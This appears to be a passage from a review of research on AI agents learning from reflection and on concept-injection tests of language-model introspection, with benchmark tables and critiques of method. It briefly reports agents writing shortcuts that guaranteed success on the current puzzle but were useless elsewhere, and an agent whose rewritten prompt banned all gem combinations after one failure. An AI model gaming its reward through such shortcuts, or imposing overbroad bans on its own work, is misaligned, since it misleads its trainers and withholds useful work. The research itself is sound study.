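The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with seven versions of the reflections and tested it on competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and WebShop:

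| Reflection used in training | AIME 2024 | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| About the same problem | 73.3% | 64.7% |
| Fixed general advice, such as checking each step | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Only "correct" or "incorrect" | 67.2% | 56.8% |
| Same problem, sentences in random order | 66.8% | 56.1% |
| About another problem, similar length | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| Same problem, words in random order | 66.2% | 55.4% |
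| None | 65.8% | 54.2% |

Reflections about another problem were hardly better than none, which rules out the explanation that extra text, or text in the style of a reflection, improves the training. The content clearly matters, since matched reflections added 7.5 and 10.5 points, while general advice and the bare verdict each added about 1.5 to 3.

It is less clear which part of the content helps. The matched reflection that Liu and colleagues print for a triangle-area problem is a worked answer, with base 4, height 3 and area ½ × 4 × 3 = 6, and it mentions no mistake. The model also reflects on successful attempts, where it can restate a solution already known to be correct. A mismatched reflection can't contain the answer to the current problem, so the control removes both the diagnosis and the answer. A comparison with matched reflections whose answers had been deleted, or with worked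 solutions that contained no diagnosis, would separate their effects.

Shuffling the sentences in the reflections removed most of the benefit. This is surprising because order should hardly matter if the sentences were independent pieces of advice. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model relies on coherent reasoning. That would make sense if many reflections are step-by-step solutions, which are harder to follow out of order.

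Liu and colleagues also sorted the reflections that failed to help. Of these, 42% gave correct but general advice, 35% misidentified the cause of the failure, and 23% were about problems that needed knowledge the model lacked. When reflections made more than ten points, the AIME score fell to 70.0%.

### Evidence from the wrong run

*REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) kept the reflection step but changed what it was based on. The system writes small programs that control a machine and improves them over many rounds. In some rounds, a language model in the role of Critic looks at a picture of how a program behaved, such as a plot of the machine's movements, and writes a diagnosis. The same model, in the role of Actor, then writes a new version without seeing the picture.

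The test task was Acrobot, in which a program has to swing up a two-part pendulum. Wang gave the Critic a picture of the program's own run, a picture of a different program's run, or a blank image. Another condition had no Critic, and the system used its calls to write more programs instead. Each condition had ten runs and the same total number of calls.

| What the Critic saw | Average calls to reach the target | Final score (higher is better) |
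|---|---|---|
| The program's own run | 5.5 | −0.135 |
| A blank image | 9.5 | −0.139 |
| A different program's run | 14.7 | −0.143 |
| No Critic | 10.3 | −0.137 |

This comparison counted diagnosis against the budget, so it addresses an objection that Bai and colleagues leave open. Diagnoses based on the right evidence helped more than the extra programs the system could have written instead, but those based on the wrong evidence seem to have been worse than no diagnosis at all. This fits the idea that a false explanation misdirects the search.

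The benefit was in speed. Every run in every condition reached the target, and the final score was not significantly better with the right picture than with no Critic (p = 0.18). In a separate test with a limit of 20 calls, the Critic made no measurable difference.

The blank image is also only a partial control, since the Critic could still reason from the program's code and score. The system also used words from the diagnosis to search its library of useful code fragments, so a better diagnosis may have helped by finding better fragments. Wang did not check whether individual diagnoses were correct.

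### Training with and without reflection

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, compared reflection with the raw record of the failure. During training, their model attempts a task, gets feedback, writes a reflection if it did not fully succeed, and tries again with the reflection in its prompt. Rewards are used to train both attempts and the reflection. The model also learns to reproduce its successful second attempts from the task alone, so it doesn't need a reflection afterwards. When it reflects on later tasks, it sees stored reflections that worked before.

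In the control condition, the model also tried twice. Instead of a reflection, it saw the complete record of its first attempt and a general instruction to do better. The tasks were HotPotQA and two puzzles on a grid. In FrozenLake the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it has to push a box onto a target. The puzzles used abstract letters, and the model had to work out the rules by playing. The average rewards after training, where 1 is perfect, were:

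| Task and model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Second attempt, no reflection | Reflection, no memory | Reflection and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| HotPotQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| FrozenLake, Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| HotPotQA, Olmo-3-7B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
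| Sokoban, Olmo-3-7B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle columns, since neither condition used memory. Reflection did better in all six cases, though by only 0.01 in one. A second chance and a full record of the failure therefore explain only part of the gain, though it can be a large part. For Qwen on Sokoban, about two thirds of the improvement over ordinary training came without reflection.

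The two conditions also differ in a way unrelated to diagnosis. On the second attempt, the reflection model's prompt included only the short reflection, while the control model's prompt included the whole failed attempt, parts of which it might have copied. Testing a neutral summary of the first attempt, with no explanation of what went wrong, would show whether this difference matters. In these puzzles, a reflection can also help by recording a rule of the game, such as which letter marks a hole, but that is closer to taking notes on the environment than to understanding one's own mistake.

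Olmo's Sokoban score was lower with memory (0.20) than without it (0.24), though the difference is small enough that it could be chance. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model that reflects poorly may store inaccurate reflections early and then build on them.

They also report that training was unstable in early versions of the method, in which the model reflected on successes as well. The model sometimes wrote shortcuts that guaranteed success on the current puzzle but were useless on others. This somewhat supports the suspicion that matched reflections in *SRPO* worked partly by passing on answers.

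### Rewarding reflections that lead to success

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) trains the reflection step itself. When a model fails a task, it writes a reflection and tries again. If the second try succeeds, training rewards only the tokens of the reflection. The aim is for the model to get better at reflecting in general instead of memorising solutions.

They used two tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In the other, it has to call the right software function with the right values. Results for four of the models were:

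| Task and model | First try | Second try | First try after training | Second try after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |
| Function calls, Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6% | 34.8% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Function calls, Qwen2-7B | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |

Every model's success rate rose after a second try, but it could not have fallen, because the models retried only the problems they had failed. Bensal and colleagues did not test a second try without a reflection, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the gain came from the reflections. If all Countdown problems were equally hard, the smallest model, which solved 6% on its first try, would solve 11.6% within two independent tries (1 − 0.94²), more than the 10.2% it reached with a reflection. A real retry without a reflection would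 do less well, because the problems a model fails are harder than average.

Most of the improvement from training appeared on the first try, before the model had written any reflection. In Bensal and colleagues' analysis of the errors, the smallest Qwen model broke the rule about which numbers it could use on 73.7% of the Countdown problems before training and 34.3% afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter model broke that rule more often after training, on 55.6% of problems instead of 39.1%, but it almost stopped missing the target. The researchers suggest that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning in general, but these two models seem to have learned habits specific to the task. The models' scores on four other benchmarks, including two of mathematics, mostly changed by less than a point, so the training did little damage to other abilities but didn't noticeably improve them.

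## Whether lessons last and carry over to new situations

Most experiments on reflection let an agent retry the task it has just failed. If reflection is a form of learning, a lesson should also help after the agent has done other work, and on tasks that look different. Three benchmarks from 2026 test for this, and they sometimes give conflicting results about whether an agent has improved.

### Learning from recorded failures

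*BenchTrace*, from May 2026, separates what a model understands about a failure from what an agent later does about it. The researchers recorded several models and agent systems making 1,821 attempts at six kinds of task: text adventures from the Jericho collection, the simulated household ALFWorld, the grid world BabyAI, simulated science experiments, online shopping and group travel planning. When an agent got stuck, a person pointed out its failure so that it could get further and fail in new ways.

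Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash independently marked the steps where each important failure happened, named its type and explained it in a sentence. A human expert resolved their many disagreements. The two models' agreement on the type of failure, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across the tasks (1 is perfect agreement), so the answer key is somewhat uncertain even after the expert's corrections.

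Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 then reviewed the recordings. In about 94% of cases, each model detected that something could be improved, but each got all three steps of detection, localisation and diagnosis correct in fewer than 30%. They failed most often at diagnosis. Even when the prompt identified the faulty steps, GPT-4.1 named the right type of failure only 55.8% of the time, and Qwen3-32B 45.1%.

The 94% is a poor measure of the models' ability to notice errors, because every recording contained a failure and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The prompt for the text adventures also showed the agent's final score next to the maximum. Detection was much worse in travel planning, at 60% for Qwen3-32B and 66% for GPT-4.1. Agents usually got about 95% of the way through those tasks, so the failures were less obvious.

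### The failure avoidance rate

The second half of the benchmark tests behaviour. It works as follows.

1. The agent system receives a recording that contains a particular type of failure, such as repeating an action after the game has rejected it. The system processes the recording as its own past experience, for example by writing a reflection.
2. It may then receive four or nine more recordings, none of which contains that type of failure.
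3. The agent takes over another attempt just before the same type of failure originally happened.

The failure avoidance rate is the share of these tests in which the agent does not commit the failure. Cutting the attempt at that point matters because an agent that never reached the situation could otherwise seem to have learned a lesson.

A program checks whether the agent avoided the failure. For an error in a single step, it looks for any later response from the environment that matches one from the original failure. For a longer failure, such as walking in circles, it compares stretches of the new attempt with the original and counts the failure as avoided if no stretch reproduces half or more of the original responses.

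To check the program, a person and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged 180 tests. They agreed on 132, and the program matched their verdict on 81.8% of those, with higher agreement on single-step errors (88.6%) than on longer failures (74.2%). The researchers left out the 48 disputed tests, which were probably harder, so the program's accuracy across all tests is likely to be lower. The rate also improves when an agent replaces the old mistake with a new one.

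### Whether a correct diagnosis helps

For single-step errors, the researchers compared these results with the models' earlier answers about the recorded failures:

| What the model got right | Number of tests | Failure avoided | Failure avoided in all other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3,302 | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Detection and localisation | 745 | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Detection, localisation and diagnosis | 363 | 48.5% | 37.3% |

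Agents avoided the failure 11 percentage points more often when the model had got everything right about it (p < 0.0001). This suggests that reflection does more than detect failure, because a correct explanation should make no difference if an agent only needs to know that it failed.

Of the 745 tests with correct localisation, 363 also had a correct diagnosis. In the other 382, the model found the right steps but explained them wrongly. The table's totals imply that agents avoided the failure in only about 21% of these, compared with 39.6% of the tests in which the model did not find the right steps. This fits the suspicion that a confident explanation of the wrong cause is worse than a vague one.

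The first row is much less informative. *BenchTrace* found no significant link between detection and avoidance (p = 0.43), but a p-value that high with a 13.5-point difference implies that the models failed at detection in only about ten tests, too few for a reliable comparison.

The 11-point difference doesn't prove that correct diagnoses caused the better behaviour. Some mistakes may be both easier to explain and easier to avoid. The comparison also pools six tasks in which agents avoid failures at very different rates even without memory of earlier attempts. With Qwen3-32B, that rate was 15% in ALFWorld and 58% in shopping. If correct diagnoses were also more common in shopping, they would be associated with higher avoidance even if they had no effect. Finally, the models gave their diagnoses in a separate quiz, after being shown the faulty steps, and an agent's own notes may have contained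 different diagnoses.

A stronger test would randomly give agents either a correct or an incorrect diagnosis of the same failure. Wang's Acrobot experiment came closer to this by showing the Critic a run from the wrong program, which seemed to slow the search.

### Forgetting, and lessons in the wrong place

Reflexion's effect on avoidance was small. With Qwen3-32B, it beat the memory-free agent by 0.5 to 6.7 points in five of the six tasks, but scored 4.1 points lower in shopping. With GPT-4.1, which the researchers tested only on Jericho and ALFWorld, it did slightly worse than the memory-free agent on both. Some other systems did much better. MemRL, which learns which stored experiences are worth retrieving, raised GPT-4.1's avoidance rate on ALFWorld from 18.5% to 35.8%.

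To measure forgetting, the researchers varied how many recordings the agent received before the test. The results for Qwen3-32B on Jericho, when the lesson and the test came from the same recording, include these:

| System | Lesson only | Lesson and 4 others | Lesson and 9 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 23.3% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| Reflexion | 26.7% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| EvoTest, which also rewrites its own prompt | 48.1% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
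| ReMem, which decides what to keep in memory | 37.0% | 35.7% | 36.4% |

*BenchTrace* concludes that agents forget early lessons as other experience builds up. But the score of the agent without memory also fell sharply, which forgetting can't explain. The tests in the last column may have been harder, and judging by the percentages, there were only 11 or 12 of them. Each system's lead over the memory-free agent is a fairer measure. EvoTest's lead shrank from 25 points to 8, which looks like forgetting, but Reflexion's grew from 3 to 8.

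Lessons from one game can hurt an agent's play in another. In tests of this, all six memory systems scored below the memory-free agent immediately after the lesson. AutoSkill, which stores reusable skills, avoided the old type of failure most often, in 46.2% of tests compared with 26.7% without memory, but it had the lowest game score, 17.6 compared with 23.9 without memory. After nine more recordings, the gap in scores had almost closed.

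The researchers attribute this to overly specific lessons. In a detective game, one agent wrote that it should always go north from the chief's office and that the restaurant was a deadly trap. Another wrote that it should examine any object a character hands over and avoid exits that had led to death before. The first note may be more useful in the same game, but it is useless or misleading in a different one. In the charger example, "buy the $17 one" would be a specific lesson and "compare the total with the budget" a general one.

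### Knowing more without having the evidence

A game that resets after every attempt can also show what an agent retains. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, November 2026) uses Outer Wilds, in which the player explores a small solar system for about 22 minutes until its sun explodes. Everything then resets except the player's knowledge, which the player can use to reach new places. For example, a player who learns that jellyfish insulate against electricity can ride inside one through an electrical barrier.

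GPT-6.1 Sol made eight attempts at the game and recorded what it learned in a memory it could add to but not delete from. After each attempt, it answered 164 questions about the game world and had to cite the moments in its play that supported each answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon judged whether the answers were correct and whether the cited evidence supported them.

The share of questions the model answered correctly rose from 14.6% to 26.8%, or from 24 questions to 44. But the share of correct answers supported by the cited evidence fell from 75% to 79% after the first attempt, depending on the judge, to 59% to 68% after the last (26 to 30 of the 44). Some unsupported answers may have come from the model's training data, since the game dates from 2019. Others may have been good guesses, or true memories with a poor citation.

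The total also doesn't show how often the agent lost a correct answer. Yu and Tian report how many answers became correct after each attempt, and the sum of these numbers is larger than the increase in the total, so at least 15 times the agent failed a question it had answered correctly one attempt earlier. Its records were still there, so the agent evidently can't always use a lesson it has stored.

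Other measures of progress were mixed. In its first three attempts, the agent found nine "rumours", short facts that the game logs as the player discovers them. It found none in the next five, though the number of places it had reached rose from 44 to 57 and its memory grew from 618 records to 1,046. Of the 21 answers that became correct during those five attempts, 12 cited only evidence from earlier attempts. The agent may have drawn new conclusions from old observations, as the learning-cycle view would predict, but the citations don't show when it first reached those conclusions.

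The agent showed no explicit sign of belief revision. It was instructed to make a special record whenever two of its observations conflicted, but it never made one. It also answered none of the ten how-to questions.

These results come from one run, in which the agent reached 57 places and nine rumours. In a second run, without the structured memory, it reached 47 places and six rumours, but luck could explain the difference. Yu and Tian also can't tell why the rumours stopped. The agent may have planned poorly, or it may have known where to go and failed to steer there.

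### Which agents improved at unfamiliar games

For *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026), Li and colleagues invented 20 text games with unusual rules so that models could not rely on prior knowledge. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. They tested eleven models in the same harness, OpenCode, which kept the history of earlier rounds. The table gives each model's mean score and its Learning Gain, the rise in score from the first rounds to the last.

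| Model | Mean score | Learning Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2 | +19.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 39.9 | +10.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.2 | +14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | +9.2 |

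All eleven models improved. Qwen 3.8 Max gained the most, but single runs typically varied by about 4 points, so its lead over the next few models could be due to chance. The harness also mattered. In Claude Code, Opus 5 gained 27.1 points and had a higher mean score, 62.3.

Li and colleagues also had 21 to 30 students play each game. They stress that the best human player reached a higher peak than any agent, but they picked that player separately for each game after seeing the results. The average participant had a mean score of 31.2 and a gain of 10.4, and ten of the eleven models did better on both.

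The gains varied widely between games. The table compares Opus 5 in three setups. The agent without memory is essential because some games present a new situation each round, which may be easier or harder than the last.

| Game | What the player has to work out | No memory | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedEye | Who is sinking a ship, and how to stop it | −22.2 | +68.9 | +55.6 |
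| Roommates | Which tenants get on together | −64.3 | +66.6 | +33.4 |
| SynergyCorp | What each new boss likes | −1.3 | +36.3 | +39.3 |
| Haunted Inn | Which guests can't share or adjoin rooms | +12.5 | +34.6 | +38.3 |
| Castaway | How to escape from an island | +2.9 | −0.4 | +61.3 |
| Lost and Found | Who owns a lost item | −0.6 | −3.7 | +1.6 |
| Butterfly | How traits pass to offspring | −19.0 | −10.5 | +11.2 |

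In Butterfly, most agents got worse with or without memory, so the later rounds were probably harder. In Lost and Found, Opus 5 averaged 90 even without memory, so there was little left to learn. Agents improved most clearly in RedEye, which repeats the same story every round. Opus 5 failed at first, gradually combined the clues about the passengers, and achieved a perfect rescue in all three OpenCode runs.

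### Written lessons or the full record

Li and colleagues also compared Reflexion with an agent that simply kept the complete record of earlier rounds in its prompt. They used Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5 Mini. Averaged over the three models, the mean scores were:

| What the agent carried over | Ten games that stayed the same | Ten games that changed each round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.4 | 33.7 |
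| Written reflections | 37.0 | 46.1 |
| The complete record | 42.8 | 46.5 |

Both forms of memory helped, which is evidence that these agents learned from experience and did not just benefit from more chances. The complete record was better overall, but almost all of its advantage came from games that stayed the same, where an exact map or recipe remains useful and a short reflection may leave it out. When the details changed, a reflection summarizing the rules did about as well on average, but the results varied by model. Opus 5 did 7 points better with reflections than with the complete record, while Kimi K3 did 10 points worse. Running Opus 5 with reflections also cost much less, at an estimated $0.79 per round compared with $3.09.

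A more direct test of transfer used only the ten changing games. Agents played ten rounds, either with a new situation each round or with the same one throughout. With Reflexion, Opus 5 improved by 2.7 points per round when the situation changed and 3.3 when it didn't, so most of its learning carried over. In OpenCode, the same model kept a similar share of its improvement, at 3.5 points compared with 4.1. Sonnet 5 improved less than half as much when the situation changed, at 2.2 points compared with 4.9.

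In earlier rounds of SynergyCorp, Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk indicated what that boss liked. When it met new bosses in the tenth round, it often picked the right action at once and scored 137. Sonnet 5 tested each boss from scratch and scored 67. GPT-5 Mini made a cruder mistake in Poisoner, where the player has to work out a king's tastes. Its notes contained a rule to always serve the dish at the same position on the menu, even though the menu changed.

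Lessons can also be too broad. In GemForge, where players combine stones into more valuable gems, an agent using EvoTest tried to combine jade and opal and got worthless slag. Its rewritten prompt then banned all combinations of gems at that level, including ones it had never tried. Its scores over five rounds were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83, out of a possible 791.

### When the measures disagree

| Benchmark | What counts as improvement | What it can miss |
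|---|---|---|
| *BenchTrace* | Avoiding a known type of failure | New mistakes, and whether the agent completes the task |
| *AstronautBench* | More correct answers, better evidence for them, and more discoveries | Skill that the agent can't put into words |
| *Learn2Play Bench* | Higher scores in later rounds | Why the score rose |

*BenchTrace* reports the sharpest difference between completing tasks and avoiding a known error. In BabyAI, ReMem completed 33.5% of tasks, compared with 4.9% for the agent without memory, but it avoided the target failure in only 14.6% of tests, compared with 24.0%. AutoSkill showed the opposite pattern when it moved to a new Jericho game. Avoiding one error is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing a task well, particularly when the agent can recover from the error.

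*AstronautBench* combines two of its measures into a score that adds a point for a correct answer with good evidence and subtracts one for a correct answer without it. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this score fell from 7.3 to 4.9 according to one judge and rose from 8.5 to 9.8 according to the other. The formula is also odd because wrong answers don't change the score, so an agent could score higher by getting a question wrong than by answering it correctly without good evidence.

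The three benchmarks would also rate the GemForge agent differently. After one combination of gems failed, the agent banned all combining. It would do well on failure avoidance, because the ban ensured that it never repeated the failed combination. *Learn2Play Bench* counts the rise in its score from 46 to 83 as a small improvement. A check like the one in *AstronautBench* would reject the rule, because one failed combination can't show that all the others will fail.

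## Experiments that alter or read a model's internal states

Scores and failure counts measure what an agent does after it reflects, but not whether its notes describe anything that happened inside the model. Since 2025, researchers have tested this more directly by changing a model's activations and asking whether it notices anything. They know the right answer because they made the change. In related experiments, they only measure the activations and test whether the model can predict or control the measurements.

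### How concept injection works

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers, adds its own values to them and passes the list on. Concept injection alters this list partway up the stack. Lindsey did this in four steps.

1. Obtain the pattern. The model receives a request such as "Tell me about bread", and the researcher records its activations at one layer just before it answers. Subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words leaves a pattern that should represent bread.
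2. Add the pattern. The researcher multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at that layer while the model reads the question and writes its reply.
3. Ask. The prompt explains that the researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. Score the reply. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, checks that the reply is coherent, claims a detection, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept.

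In symbols, where a is a recorded activation, h the activation during the test and α the strength:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

h′ = h + αv

Real lists have thousands of numbers, but suppose the list had only three, (5, 1, 2) for bread and (1, 1, 3) on average for other words. Subtracting the second list from the first gives the pattern (4, 0, −1), and at strength 2 the researcher would add (8, 0, −2).

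The order of the reply matters because injecting a concept makes a model likely to write about it anyway. In one failed trial, the model reported detecting nothing, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, where it made no sense, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. It could have inferred this from its own sentence, as an outside reader could.

A model's claim to have detected an injected pattern is better evidence of introspection than its naming of the concept. The pattern can make the model produce the word without any self-observation, as in Lindsey's "love" example, but it has no obvious connection to the idea of tampering. To answer correctly whether its activations were altered, the model has to compute something further, such as whether they fit the rest of the conversation.

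### What the Claude models reported

Lindsey tested nine Claude models released before Sonnet 4.5. The best two, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials when the injection used the most favourable strength and layer, about two thirds of the way up the model. Picking the best settings after seeing the results tends to exaggerate a rate, but a variant of the prompt gave a similar 18% in 50 trials.

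The models in public use gave no false positives in 100 trials without injection, so their true false positive rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. A model that claimed detections at random could not have a rate that low and still answer correctly 20% of the time.

At low strengths, the model usually failed to detect the injection. Sometimes it denied an injection while showing its effects, as when it wrote "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm" after an injection of "ocean". At high strengths, it wrote about the injected concept, such as dust or vegetables, instead of answering the question, or produced garbled text.

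The type of pattern also mattered. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random patterns had to be much stronger for the model to detect them, and even then it reported only 9 of 100. At a suitable strength, the model detected reversed concept patterns, which have no clear meaning, about as well as the originals. But the things it named, such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", had no discernible connection to the reversed patterns, so it may detect a change without knowing what the change represents.

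The explanation in the prompt helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of trials without injection and 42% with it, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. An agent reviewing its own work would not normally be told to look for a particular kind of interference.

### Disowning words put in the model's mouth

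In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model used something like introspection without being asked to. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

Opus 4.1 could have disowned "bread" just by rereading the conversation, since the word did not fit the sentence. To test this, Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations over the earlier sentence, leaving the text unchanged. The model then disowned the word less often and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it.

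The effect depended on the match between the injected concept and the forced word, and injecting an unrelated word did not work as well. Injecting the right concept after the forced word, while the model was reading the question about that word, did not have the same effect either. The model's verdict therefore depended partly on what it had computed before the word appeared. Injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network, earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms.

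This is good evidence that earlier activations causally affect the model's later judgement about its own output, but weaker evidence that the model observes an intention. A circuit that checks whether a word was predictable from earlier activations would produce the same result, and language models learn to predict words. The made-up reasons also show that the model's answer can depend on its internal state even when its explanation is confabulated.

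### Signals that fade before the answer

A model may carry information about an injection that its answer does not reveal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, during the first exchange of a conversation. They had written that exchange in advance, so its text was identical with and without injection. They stopped the injection before asking the model about it. To detect the injection, the model had to use the stored results of its earlier computation, because the text held no clue and the injection was no longer active.

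They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". With a plain question, this rose from 0.2% without injection to 0.3% with it, so sampled answers would almost never have revealed a detection. They then gave the model a document explaining how earlier activations can influence later computation, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" with an injection rose to 39.9%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

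They looked for the signal inside the network with the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last and calculates which word the model would choose at that point. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar pattern in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without injection.

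The informative document did not help every model. The table shows the average of the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers, for which chance is 50%:

| Model | Plain question | With the document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama's probability of answering "yes" was 97% even without an injection. Its score below 50% implies that an injection lowered that probability to about 73%. The document seems to have made Llama more likely to answer "yes", while it helped the Qwen models distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one.

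When asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the smaller Qwen model was 68% accurate without any document and 84% accurate with meaningless filler text of the same length, so the content of a document isn't always what helps. A model could also answer that question from the direct effect of the concept, without detecting that anyone had injected it. The rise from 0.3% to 39.9% is therefore evidence that information about the injection was available, but it does not show what kind of process used it.

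### A circuit with a default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 500 concepts to look for the mechanism behind detection in Gemma3-27B. They broke the model's computation into features, patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of content, and found two groups of features that together could explain detection.

One group, called gates, sits in later layers and pushes the answer towards "no". Gates are most active when there is no injection. The other group, called evidence carriers, sits in earlier layers just above the injection and responds to unusual activity. Different concepts activate different carriers. For example, an injection of "granite" activates a feature for geological terms. The carriers reduce the gates' activity, and once it is low enough, the model can answer "yes".

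The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they reset the most important gates to their values without injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, even though the injected pattern was still there. When they copied the gates' values from runs with injection into runs without it, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of cases. The gates therefore affect the answer but don't fully account for it. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and removing the most important ones reduced detection only modestly.

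Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it could not detect injections. It claimed to detect one in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, the ability appeared with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. Training on the better answers alone did not produce it. The subject matter of the pairs made little difference, and it remains unclear why this kind of training should help a model detect changes in its activations.

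Macar and colleagues also suspected that models learn to deny having internal states as part of learning to refuse requests. They removed the directions in Gemma's activations that produce refusals, then repeated the test at a fairly low injection strength:

| | Ordinary model | Refusal directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detected it and named the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
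| False positives | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Removing refusals raised detections much more than false positives, so the model did not simply say "yes" more often in all cases. But it named the concept in only 38% of its detections, down from 43%. The change made the model more willing or able to report a disturbance, but no better at identifying the concept.

The gates remained after this change, so they are not just part of the refusal mechanism. In a related finding, Lindsey had seen that some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals did better than the public models, while others gave many false positives.

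In a further experiment, Macar and colleagues trained a single fixed pattern of numbers that stayed in the model throughout. They trained it on 400 concepts, supplying the correct answers. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by about 75 points with no false positives. Because the training taught the model what to report, the result is better evidence that the information is accessible than that ordinary models use it.

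### A push towards "yes"

Critics have a simpler explanation for many of these detections. The models almost always answer "no" without injection, so anything that makes "yes" more likely will look like detection. Lindsey had already tested for this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often.

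That control can miss a general push because it counts only final answers. The strength of a preference is easier to see in the log odds, log(P(yes)/P(no)). Suppose an injection adds 5 to the log odds for every question:

| Question | Chance of "yes" before | Chance of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | 5% | 88% |
| Does 1 + 1 = 3? | 0.0006% | 0.09% |

The model would appear to detect injections and to be unaffected on arithmetic, even though the push was the same in both cases. A fair control has to compare the sizes of the shifts.

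*Introspection or entropy?* makes this comparison in open models while replicating Lindsey's experiment. It concludes that current open models meet neither of its two conditions for distinguishing introspection from reports that merely vary with an internal state. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, injection shifts the answer towards "yes" regardless of the question, which fully explains the model's apparent success at detection. Macar and colleagues describe a similar finding by Victor Godet, who saw about the same shift when asking a Mistral model whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3.

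Larger models don't fit this explanation as well. Lederman and Mahowald examined the internal states of theirs during ordinary questions whose answer was "no", and found that injection substantially lowered the odds of "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injection shifted the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with clear answers. When they replaced the concept patterns with random noise of the same size, the probability of "yes" rose by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. Godet himself later found that a model could detect injections better than chance in a task that did not require a yes or no answer.

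Macar and colleagues argue that a simple push towards answering "yes" would correspond to one direction in the space of activations. They took the direction that separates the average detected concept from the average missed one, and replaced detected concepts' values along it with those of missed concepts. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. If only this direction mattered, it should have fallen to about 9%, the rate for missed concepts. In 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both the difference between them and its opposite, which can't both push the answer towards "yes" along a single direction.

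But they could both make the model less certain. If injection creates general uncertainty, it will raise a low probability of "yes" regardless of the pattern's direction. Results from the smaller Qwen model provide some evidence for this. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions this was more than the rise on the introspection question, though with the informative document the probability of "yes" on the introspection question changed by 39.1 points.

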